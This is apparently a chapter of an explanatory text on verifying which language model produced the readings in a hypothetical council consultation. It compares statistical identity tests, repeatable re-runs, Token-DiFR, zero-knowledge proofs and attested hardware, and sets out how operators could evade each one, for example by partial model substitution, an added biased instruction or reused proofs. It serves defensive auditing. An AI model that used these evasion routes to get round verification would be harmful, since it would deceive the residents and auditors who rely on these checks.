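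A text classifier, a program that has learned to recognise a model by its writing style, does better. Cai and colleagues cite earlier results of about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart, and about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. But when they trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed copies, accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing.

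Classifiers are also less accurate if the model changes during a conversation. Tian's best classifier detected Claude Haiku substituted for the larger Claude Sonnet in 87% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 6–10%. Detection fell to 54% if Sonnet had written the first four replies, because Haiku's replies took on the style of the earlier ones. This problem affects systems that draft group statements over several rounds, but not those that read each comment separately.

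### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues compare the answers statistically, using a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Let *y* and *y*′ be two answers from the reference copy, *z* and *z*′ two from the service, and *k* a measure of how similar two answers are. Then

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where E stands for the average. If both sets come from the same model, an answer resembles those in the other set as much as those in its own, and the distance is zero. For longer texts, *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or character. For one-word answers it is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

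Suppose the auditor sends the mother's comment ten times to each. The reference copy reads it as "park" eight times and "housing" twice, while the service reads it as "park" three times and "housing" seven times. There are 90 ways to pick one answer and then another from the same set. The two match in 58 of them for the reference copy and 48 for the service. One answer from each set can be paired in 100 ways, of which 38 match. The estimated distance is

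58/90 + 48/90 − 2 × 38/100 = 0.42.

To find out whether chance could explain this, she shuffles the 20 answers, splits them into two sets of ten, recomputes the distance, and repeats this thousands of times. About 7% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 0.42, so with a false-alarm rate of 5% she can't reject H₀. With 20 answers in each set and the same proportions, the share would be about 0.4%, and she could reject it.

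In practice she would use many comments. Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 Wikipedia passages, an average of ten times each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed copies and copies with a hidden watermark. For a completely different model, the rate was between 75% and 100%.

The test can also allow for more than one legitimate version of the model. In their survey of commercial services, Gao and colleagues accepted both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version, and rejected a service only if its answers differed from both. They set each comparison to raise a false alarm at most 1% of the time, so a service running either version would be wrongly rejected at most 1% of the time.

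But MMD reacts to any difference in the text, however trivial. Zhu, Ye and colleagues found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) that MMD flagged one service in 100% of trials because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, MMD flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

### Ranking each answer

The test that Zhu and colleagues propose needs only one answer per request from the service. The auditor generates *m* = 100 answers to the same request with her reference copy and gives all 101 a score. For each word, the score takes its place in the announced model's list of likely next words, and then averages the logarithms of those places. A high score means that the answer is surprising. The rank of the service's answer is

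*r* = (number of reference answers with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score) / *m*,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 reference answers have a lower score and none has the same one, *r* is 0.62. Over many requests, the announced model's ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another model's tend to cluster. One-word readings would produce so many ties that *r* would be mostly random, which is another reason to collect explanations.

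Because the test uses ordinary requests, the auditor can apply it to the explanations from the published run. The auditor doesn't need to send separate audit requests, which a service may treat differently if it recognises them.

With 100 requests, the test had an average detection rate of 86–90% for hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. This average covers all shares of altered answers, from none to all. The average was 39–64% for copies compressed to 4 bits per weight and about 5%, the test's intended false-alarm rate, for 8-bit copies of two of the three models. When the same model ran on a different type of processor, the test rejected it in 6–9% of trials, compared with 8–14% for MMD.

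Tian extends the idea to closed models and long conversations by buying reference answers from the official provider. The provider's model has to continue the same conversation, because earlier exchanges change how a model answers. A test based on random numbers that used references from new conversations wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them. The ranking test had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and a detection rate of 81% when it used four references for each of four replies, all from the same conversation. The 16 reference answers cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

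### When only some requests go to another model

A host can save money and attract less attention by sending only some of the requests to a cheaper model. If that share is *s*, the service's probabilities are a mixture:

P_service = (1 − *s*) × P_announced + *s* × P_substitute.

If the substitute handles only a fraction *s* of requests, the difference from the announced model shrinks to *s* times its full size, and MMD, which is a squared distance, shrinks to *s*² times. Suppose the announced model reads the mother's comment as "park" 80% of the time and the substitute does so 30% of the time. If the substitute handles every request, the MMD is 0.5. If it handles 20% of them, the service answers "park" 70% of the time and the MMD is only 0.02, so the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution equally well. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's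 answers with those of an 8-bit copy, the detection rate was about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

Counting individual odd answers is more promising, because a substitute's answer is just as odd whether it is one in five or one in fifty. Mei and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this in three steps:

1. They measure how surprising each answer is to the announced model. The surprise of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability, and an answer's score is

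   *z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

If a typical answer has a surprise of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a surprise of 58 scores 3.6, because it is 3.6 standard deviations above typical. The test then uses the temperature at which the scores add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes differences that affect all the answers, such as a host's choice of a higher temperature. The test flags the service if more answers still score above 3 than an honest service would produce under any of 16 to 19 permitted configurations, allowing a 5% false-alarm rate for each configuration.

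Mei and colleagues tested the method on 143,955 responses from 26 ordinary honest services and six substitute models. With 200 requests, no honest service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The table gives detection rates when another model replaced part of the answers of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights. Short answers had at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and long answers had at most 400.

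| Substitute | Short, 5% replaced | Short, 10% | Short, 25% | Long, 5% replaced | Long, 10% | Long, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from another family | 76% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 29% | 83% | 100% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, run by another company | 9% | 33% | 73% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 11% | 42% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

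The last row shows that the method can miss a closely related model almost completely. The list of permitted configurations also has to be realistic. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 27%. In their comparison, MMD and the ranking test detected none of the 10% mixtures, but the researchers had adapted both tests to the same list of configurations. They work for TokenRhythm Technologies, and nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison yet.

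Other methods use questions that bring out differences between models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, which has models make random choices, uses a small trial to predict how many requests the audit will need, and estimates the share of requests that another model answers. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a host money and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. But a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none in so few checks.

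For the station site, sending a small random share of comments to another model can do only limited damage. Suppose the true result is a tie, with 4,300 comments each for housing and the park, and the host sends a random 10% of all comments to another model. About 430 of these favour the park. The other model would have to misread 300 of them as housing, with no errors the other way, to produce the published lead of 600. If the host instead sends only 300 park comments, a 3% share is enough. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about six from the other model, so the auditor would have to reread the comments to find out whether the lead is real.

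### Where the service shows its probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in a very cheap test. They send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities. They repeat this ten times, average the values for each token, and compare the averages with those from the reference copy or an earlier date.

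The test used 290 slightly altered versions of five models. Given an altered and an unaltered model picked at random, the measure ranks the altered one as more different 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for MMD and 50% for guessing. It could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for MMD.

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned these probabilities. Cai and colleagues add that the probabilities vary slightly with hardware and software, and that a provider can defeat the test by hiding them.

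Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 services every hour for more than four months. They found likely changes at a rate of about 2.2 a year per service at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes come at random, a six-week consultation would have about a 22% chance of at least one change on a Fireworks service and 9% on a Chutes service. The test doesn't show whether a change came from a new model or new hardware, and they don't try to separate the two.

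### An alarm in the station count

Suppose the station system runs a public model on a rented service and reads comments as they arrive over two weeks. The auditor applies Mei's method to 200 explanations and finds 14 highly unusual ones, but the permitted configurations allow only seven.

She shouldn't accuse anyone yet. If five of every hundred councils had a substituted model, a test with Tian's rates would flag about four of them and about five of the 95 honest councils, so more than half of the alarms would be false. Testing a second sample would rule out most false alarms caused by chance, but a legitimate setting that she forgot to allow for would set off the alarm again.

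If the alarm persists, the possible causes leave different evidence:

| Cause | What the auditor would expect | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | The answers change on one date, often for the host's other customers too | A reference copy of the new release gives matching answers |
| Changed setting | All answers become somewhat more or less predictable | The announced model matches at another temperature or precision |
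| Changed instruction | Requests without the council's instruction get the usual answers, but some comments get different readings | The reference copy matches when it receives the new instruction |
| Replaced model | No permitted setting or instruction makes the reference copy match | The answers match those of a particular other model |

The auditor should check the dates first. In this case, 12 of the 14 unusual explanations come from the second week, although each week supplied about half the sample. The host's log records a new release of the model at the start of that week. When she uses the new release as her reference for the second week's comments, the excess disappears. A routine update is therefore the most likely cause, but the council's claim about which model it used is still false for the second week. People need to check the readings from that week separately.

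References also go out of date. In one of Tian's trials, they were two to four days older than the replies under test, and 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations set off an alarm. If the model is closed, the auditor should generate the references at the same time as the replies. If its weights are public, she can keep a copy of each release and run it when needed.

If the dates had revealed nothing, she could have compared scores from a text classifier with a score based on the exact probabilities of the words. In Tian's tests, the classifier scores hardly changed with a new temperature, an added instruction or 8-bit compression, while the probability-based score detected a new temperature every time. If only the probability-based score detects a change, the announced model is more likely to have been reconfigured than replaced. She could then have tried other temperatures and precisions, and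 then changes to the instruction.

A changed instruction is easy to mistake for a replaced model. One service in Mei's study ran the advertised model but added its own instruction, and the method flagged the service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The auditor should therefore ask for the full text that reached the model, including anything the host added, and compare its hash with the council's commitment.

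The size of the difference doesn't identify the cause either. Gao and colleagues found one service selling a Llama model whose answers were about as far from the original as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only if the answers match a specific other model, and they say even a match supports that conclusion without proving it. A match also doesn't show intent to deceive, as a host might have sent requests to another model because the announced one was overloaded.

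A provider that cooperates in advance can make a model's identity easier to check. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each model a secret bias toward certain words in the summary of its reasoning, which an auditor with the key can detect. But this identifies only the model that wrote the summary, and the mark would still match if another model had produced the reading "housing". Evidence about the reading must come from re-running it with the committed seed or from attested hardware, which signs a statement of the software it has loaded.

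### The right model can give the wrong result

The version of Grok on the social network X answered users under altered instructions three times in 2025, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. The model itself could have been the announced one in all three incidents.

The same could happen at the station site. Suppose somebody adds the line "If the writer mentions a need for homes, choose housing" to the council's instruction. The mother's comment and 299 other park comments now count for housing. If the auditor tests the model without the instruction, its answers match the reference copy's. They also match if she tests it with the instruction from the council's folder and the biased line was already there when the council committed to it, because the reference copy then makes the same 300 mistakes.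 To notice the problem, she would have to read the instruction and compare the model's readings with the comments.

Conversely, a substituted model can count correctly. Suppose a cheaper model reads 400 comments differently from the announced one, moving 200 from housing to the park and 200 the other way. A good identity test might easily detect the substitution, but housing's lead would still be 600. Gao and colleagues compared services on programming tasks and found that services with a larger distance between their outputs tended to differ more in accuracy. But distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation, and some services with very different answers were almost equally accurate.

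The council's claim about the model would still be false, and it would owe residents an explanation. But whether the result stands depends on a blind rereading of the comments, not on the identity test.

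## Proving which system produced the result

Statistical tests can show that a service's answers resemble those of the announced model, but not that the model produced a particular reading. To establish that, the auditor can rerun the committed system, ask for a mathematical proof of the calculation, or rely on attested hardware. Each method ties a reading such as "park" to the files whose hash the council published before the form opened.

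### Why a second run can differ from the first

The same model, given the same comment and settings, often gives different answers because computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, the sum rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. If it subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adds 0.4, it gets 0.4.

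A language model adds up thousands of products for every score it computes. To save time, the processor splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part and combines the results. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* (2026) that the split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is handling together. The mother's comment can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, even if nobody has changed the model.

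Usually the difference is too small to change a word. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again alongside others. Most answers began with hundreds of identical tokens, and some matched for all 512. But after the first different token the answers quickly diverged, because a model bases each token on the ones before it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same input 1,000 times with random word choice turned off, produced 80 different answers.

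When the system reads each comment as a single word, a second run can differ only at that word, and only if two options have nearly equal scores. Human readers would argue about those comments too. In a close vote, the losing side will want to know why the second run gave some of them a different reading.

### Making the run repeatable

Engineers can remove this variation by making the processor add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, both offer such a mode. This mode is slower because the processor can no longer choose the fastest way to split each sum. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests at once generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

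LLM-42, their alternative, works like this:

1. The server generates tokens by the usual fast method but doesn't release them yet.
2. It recomputes a block of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same.
3. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens.
4. If they differ, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

Recomputing a block takes much less time than generating it, because the model can process all its tokens at once. More than half of the requests never had to roll back. The amount of extra computation depends on how many requests need repeatable answers, which helps a company that serves many kinds of customers. The council would gain less, because it would need repeatable answers for all its comments.

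The slow method adds only a few minutes of generation time anyway. If the model writes 20 tokens per comment, including a short explanation, 10,000 comments need 200,000 tokens. Generating them takes about eight minutes at 415 tokens a second, compared with four at the higher speed, plus the time to process the comments themselves.

A repeatable run also needs the same type of processor and the same software versions, so the council's folder lists both. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the processor requirement can be relaxed. Given the right information about the original run, presumably including its batches, a program reproduced the results exactly without the slow settings. It could do so on other Nvidia processors by imitating how the original processor rounds.

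Cankaya wants exact matches because a dishonest operator could hide changes within a tolerance. If the auditor accepts mismatches in 1% of readings as rounding, the council can change 100 park readings to housing, which adds 200 to housing's lead.

### Re-running the station count

The auditor starts after the council has published the hash of its readings. She draws 100 record numbers at random and runs the committed system on those records. If someone has altered 3% of the readings, she has a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. In an exactly repeatable setup, a single mismatch shows that the committed system didn't produce that reading under the committed settings. Without exact repeatability, a mismatch is much weaker evidence. For example, if rounding changes one reading in 200, 100 honest readings have about a 39% chance of including at least one mismatch.

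With public weights, the auditor has little reason to stop at 100, because re-running all 10,000 takes minutes. A sample is more useful if each check takes a lot of time or money, or if she is allowed to see only some of the comments. If the system first draws up a list of topics from all the comments, as Consult does, she also has to re-run that step, which requires every record.

### Token-DiFR

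When exact repetition isn't possible, the auditor can measure how far each published token is from the one her reference copy would have chosen. Karvonen and colleagues call their method Token-DiFR. It relies on the way most software makes random choices: the program gives each possible token a score, adds a random number generated from the seed, and picks the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same random numbers, so only rounding can separate an honest run from hers. The gap for one token is

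gap = highest total among all tokens − total of the published token,

where each total is the token's score plus the temperature times its random number.

Suppose the temperature is 1. For the mother's comment, "park" has a score of 2.0 and a random number of 0.2, which add up to 2.2. "Housing" has 1.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1.9, so the reference copy picks "park". If the council published "park", the gap is 0, and if it published "housing", the gap is 0.3. The auditor uses trusted runs on several processors to measure how large the gaps caused by rounding usually are. If those rarely exceed 0.05, a gap of 0.3 needs an explanation.

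She runs the comment and the published answer through the reference copy together and gets the scores for every position in one pass, without generating the text again. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with altered settings. They measured success by AUC, where 1 means the test separates altered runs from honest ones perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. For models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, or 15 station readings of 20 tokens each. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

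The shared seed also makes the test harder to evade than a comparison of averages. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its answers were, on average, as surprising as the original's. A test based on average surprise then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

However, the published results are averages over many tokens, so they establish whether a batch of answers as a whole came from the announced model, but not whether each answer did. That is a weakness in the station case, where someone might alter only 300 readings. In one experiment, a simulated bug replaced the model's normal choice 1% of the time with a random pick between the two most likely tokens. For one of the models, when the honest runs came from different kinds of processors, the average gap couldn't reveal the bug, but scores that gave more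 weight to rare large gaps could. The auditor should therefore check the gap for the word that decides each reading, "park" or "housing", as well as the average over the explanation.

A related method has the operator save compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Two tokens are enough to detect that the model was compressed to 4 bits, but the fingerprints don't show that the model chose the text. The council could write "housing" itself, run the right model over that text, and hand over valid fingerprints.

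### Auditing a few requests to a secret model

Token-DiFR needs the weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider prove its work only for requests that an auditor selects. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and, while answering, commits to the scores behind every token. For each selected request, it must prove how far those scores are from the ones the committed model would give at full precision. Small differences are consistent with rounding, and large ones suggest another model. Because few requests need a proof, the method slowed the service by only about 1%.

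The number of requests depends on the share α that the provider answers dishonestly and on the chance *q* that the method recognises such an answer. To have a 95% chance of catching the provider, the auditor needs

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α*q*)

requests. Guo and colleagues give an example with α = 10% and *q* = 1%, which comes to about 3,000. This is negligible for a service that answers billions of requests a day.

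The formula is less favourable for the station count, where 3% of the readings are altered. With the same *q*, it requires a sample of about 10,000, which is as many as there are comments. A sample of 100 would be enough if the method recognised every altered reading. Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider wants to save money and therefore cheats on at least 10% of requests. A council that wants housing to win has no such reason to cheat often, since altering 300 readings would be enough.

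They also assume that the provider can't tell the auditor's requests from other users' requests. The council's auditor can avoid that assumption by choosing among the published readings after the council has committed to them.

### Proving a reading without showing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs work for a language model's output as well as for a total of encrypted votes, and the auditor can check one without running the model. In the scheme described in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider publishes a hash of the model's weights. For each request, it then proves that the weights behind this hash, applied to the committed input, give the published output. The auditor doesn't see the weights, and the input can be hidden too. The provider still sees the input, so the proof doesn't keep residents' comments secret from the provider.

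Most of a model's computation consists of very long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* lets someone verify a sum without adding up every term. Suppose *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*, and the council claims that the four values of *g* where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 add up to 15.

1. The council adds up over *y* only and publishes the result as a formula in *x*, which is 5 + 5*x*. The auditor puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 15.
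2. She picks a random number for *x*, say 4. The formula gives 25, so the council must now show that *g*(4, 0) + *g*(4, 1) = 25.
3. The council publishes *g*(4, *y*), which is 9 + 7*y*. She puts in 0 and 1, gets 9 and 16, and confirms the 25.
4. She picks a random number for *y*, say 2. The formula gives 23. She works out *g*(4, 2) herself, gets 23 too, and accepts.

The auditor had to compute one value of *g* instead of four. With about a million terms, she would need 20 rounds but would still compute only one value. If the council had claimed 16, its first formula would have had to be false. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a number drawn at random from a huge range would almost certainly expose the difference. In a real proof, *g* contains the secret weights, and she checks its last value against the commitment to those weights.

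Some steps in a model, such as taking exponentials, are awkward to write as sums. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that provers put all permitted input-output pairs for such a step in a public table, then prove that every pair they used is in it. The calculation has to use whole numbers or fixed decimal places, so a proof usually covers a slightly rounded version of the model. The council should announce and run that version from the start, or the proof will apply to a different model from the one that processed the comments.

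### What the proofs cost

For a long time, proofs for large language models were far too slow. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. A forward pass is one run of the text through the model, and a model normally needs one for every token it writes. At that speed, proving 10,000 readings of 20 tokens each, or 200,000 passes, would take about five years.

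This estimate was too pessimistic even for 2024, because the 803 seconds cover a pass over 2,048 tokens. In principle, one pass can include the comment and the whole answer, and the proof then confirms the model's output at each position. At one pass per reading, the 10,000 readings would take 93 days. If proving time were proportional to the number of tokens, and the instruction, comment and answer totaled 220 tokens, zkLLM would need about ten days.

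Later systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second). At those rates the same work looks like this for a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Assumption | Proving time for 10,000 readings |
|---|---|
| zkLLM, one pass for each output token | 5.1 years |
| zkLLM, one pass for each reading | 93 days |
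| zkLLM, in proportion to 220 tokens per reading | 10 days |
| Sable's rates, in proportion to 220 tokens per reading | 4 to 6 hours |

Part of the improvement comes from newer hardware, and Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the weights stay secret. But *Sable* gives a similar figure, 0.56 picoseconds, for FlashProve, which does hide them, though that figure counts only the parameters each token uses. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single processor, but Xia and colleagues point out that the claim comes from a vendor's blog post. At that speed, the station readings would take between 11 and 12 hours.

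The last row of the table is probably too optimistic for short comments, because part of the work doesn't shrink with the text. In one set of measurements by Xia and colleagues, proving a training step took 38 seconds for 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048, less than seven times as long for 32 times as much text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that for small models, going from 4 to 32 tokens increased the time only about 1.8-fold. It also reports that proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a model about a hundred times smaller than zkLLM's, took 104 seconds on an ordinary server processor. A council without specialised hardware and software shouldn't count on finishing in a few hours.

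Xia and colleagues also tried to reproduce two published speeds. With zkLLM, a smaller model took about 1.9 times as long as zkLLM's developers had reported for a larger one, though on a different graphics card. DeepProve reached 89% of its reported speed.

The council can avoid most of the computation by proving only a sample of the readings. It first commits to all 10,000, then the auditor picks 100 for it to prove. Even at zkLLM's 803 seconds per proof, this takes about 22 hours. In most of the systems that Xia and colleagues review, checking a proof takes seconds or less.

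### Why scores are cheaper to prove than text

A reward model, such as the one that predicts rankings in the Habermas Machine, produces a score in a single pass. A model that writes a 20-token answer normally needs 20 passes, each depending on the one before. If the prover handles each pass separately, proving the answer takes about twenty times as much computation as proving a score from a model of the same size. The difference is smaller with newer systems that prove a whole answer at once, and a one-word reading needs no more passes than a score.

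In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built proofs for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each score took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to prove and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check. Five residents and ten draft statements require 50 scores, which would take between 41 minutes and 3 hours to prove. Proving the scores for 10,000 residents and four drafts would take between 23 and 95 days on one machine. The council could instead prove the scores for 100 randomly chosen residents in less than a day.

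These proofs cover rounded models, which put pairs of answers in the same order as the original models in 93.5% to 99% of cases. If the council published rankings from the original model but proofs from the rounded one, the rankings and proofs could differ on which of two drafts a resident preferred.

### Where a valid proof can mislead

A proof covers only the statement that its checking program verifies, and that statement may leave out something important.

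Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof of a model's calculation and changed the information around it in six ways, such as which request it belonged to, and the proof remained valid each time. A council could take a correct proof of the output "housing" for one resident's comment and attach it to the mother's comment. To prevent this, each proof must include the record's number and hash, along with the commitments to the model and the instruction.

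Before a model can process a sentence, a program converts it into numbers. In Liao and colleagues' system, the proof starts from these numbers, so it doesn't cover the conversion. Unless the auditor redoes the conversion, the council could submit the numbers for a different sentence.

In the version of zkLLM's code that Xia and colleagues tested, the proof wasn't tied to the values of the weights, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass. They describe this as a limitation of that code. An auditor who saw only "proof valid" wouldn't have noticed, so she should alter one weight herself and confirm that the check then fails. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that fixes the weights at publication, before the random challenges for any proof exist.

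Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider chooses a large model's weights so that it does no more than a much smaller one. The proof is still valid, because the provider did run the model it committed to. Publishing the weights or testing the committed model's quality makes this attack much harder to hide.

### Processors that sign what they have loaded

Some processors can set aside a protected area whose contents the rest of the computer can't read or change. They can also sign a statement about the software inside, which is called an attestation. For the station count, this would work as follows:

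1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. At start-up, the processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected area. This hash is the *measurement*.
3. The software creates its own signing key inside the area.
4. The auditor sends a random number. The processor signs this number together with the measurement and the public half of the software's key. The random number stops the council from presenting an old statement.
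5. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the one she computes from the council's committed folder.
6. The software reads the comments and signs every reading, along with the hash of the record it came from.

Steps 1 to 5 establish which software is running, and step 6 establishes that this software produced the readings. Without step 6, the council could start the right software, obtain the attestation, and publish readings from another machine.

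The measurement covers only what the processor loads before taking it. If the program later reads the instruction from a separate file, the council can change that file without changing the measurement. The measured program should therefore contain the hashes of the weights and the instruction, and stop if a file doesn't match its hash.

Attestation adds far less overhead than a proof. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of about 20% for Nvidia's H100 processor. But only some processors support it, and many companies run their models on other types.

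The auditor has to trust that the manufacturer guards its signing keys and that the protected area has no flaws. Anyone with a stolen key could sign a statement for software that never ran. In 2025, several research groups published inexpensive attacks that defeat the protection on widely used processors if the attacker has physical access to the machine. The council would have that access if it kept the server in the town hall. It should therefore rent the machine from a company with no stake in the station site, although the company's staff could then carry out such an attack.

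### Combining attestation with re-running

Attested machines can also repeat a count without showing the comments to the auditor. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this. The operator runs a model on one fixed type of processor with repeatable settings, then publishes the encrypted request and answer with a signed receipt. Anyone may challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, a group of independent operators starts attested machines with the approved software. Several key-holders each have part of the decryption key and release it only to machines with the right measurement. The machines decrypt the request, run it again and compare the new answer with the published one, byte by byte. If the answers differ, the operator loses money it deposited in advance.

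Alves and colleagues, who work for the company behind the system, write that a single honest operator is enough to detect fraud, but this is true only of noticing a mismatch. A vote settles the challenge, and their security assumptions require at least two-thirds of the deposited money to belong to honest operators.

A council that has promised to keep comments confidential could use a simpler version. Three organisations would hold the parts of the key, and the housing and park campaigns would each choose an operator for one of two machines. Both machines would re-run all 10,000 readings, and nobody would have to read a comment unless their results differed.

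### Choosing between the methods

None of the methods can show whether the committed system was fair or the committed records were complete. If the council deleted 600 park comments before it hashed the records, every reading of the remaining comments could still be repeatable, provable and correctly signed. The same is true if the committed instruction favours housing. Liao and colleagues write that their proofs don't show that a reward model is well trained or unbiased.

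The methods differ in what they cost and whom the auditor has to trust:

| Method | What it establishes | Cost for the station count | Readiness | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running | The committed system gives the published readings when someone runs it again | Minutes of computing; she needs the weights and the comments | Repeatable modes exist in widely used software | Her own computer and reference copy |
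| Zero-knowledge proof | The published readings follow from the committed weights and records | Hours to days for all readings at 2026 rates; 22 hours for 100 at the 2024 rate | Mostly research systems, and some vendors' products | The cryptography, and a checking program that covers weights, record and text |
| Attested hardware | A processor loaded the committed software, and that software signed the readings | About 20% more computing | On sale for some processors | The manufacturer, the protected area, and everyone with physical access |

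*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. The four ratings are "currently deployable", "near-term" (two to three years away), "requires R&D" (five to ten years) and "speculative". For fifteen of the twenty, the underlying technology is already in commercial use.

A rating of "currently deployable" means that a major provider uses the technology, not that it would withstand an operator who wants to cheat. Ansari finds that the ratings hold only if the operator cooperates, and that no mechanism is adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. A national government running its own consultation has such resources, though a town council doesn't. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious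 on the other two.

The council could avoid most of this trouble by choosing a model with public weights, turning random word choice off and using a repeatable mode. The auditor can then re-run every reading on her own computer, and so can both campaigns if they are allowed to see the comments. If the comments are confidential, attested machines can re-run the readings. Proofs are worth using mainly if the weights have to stay secret, and in that case the company that owns the model has to produce the proofs, because the council doesn't have the weights either.
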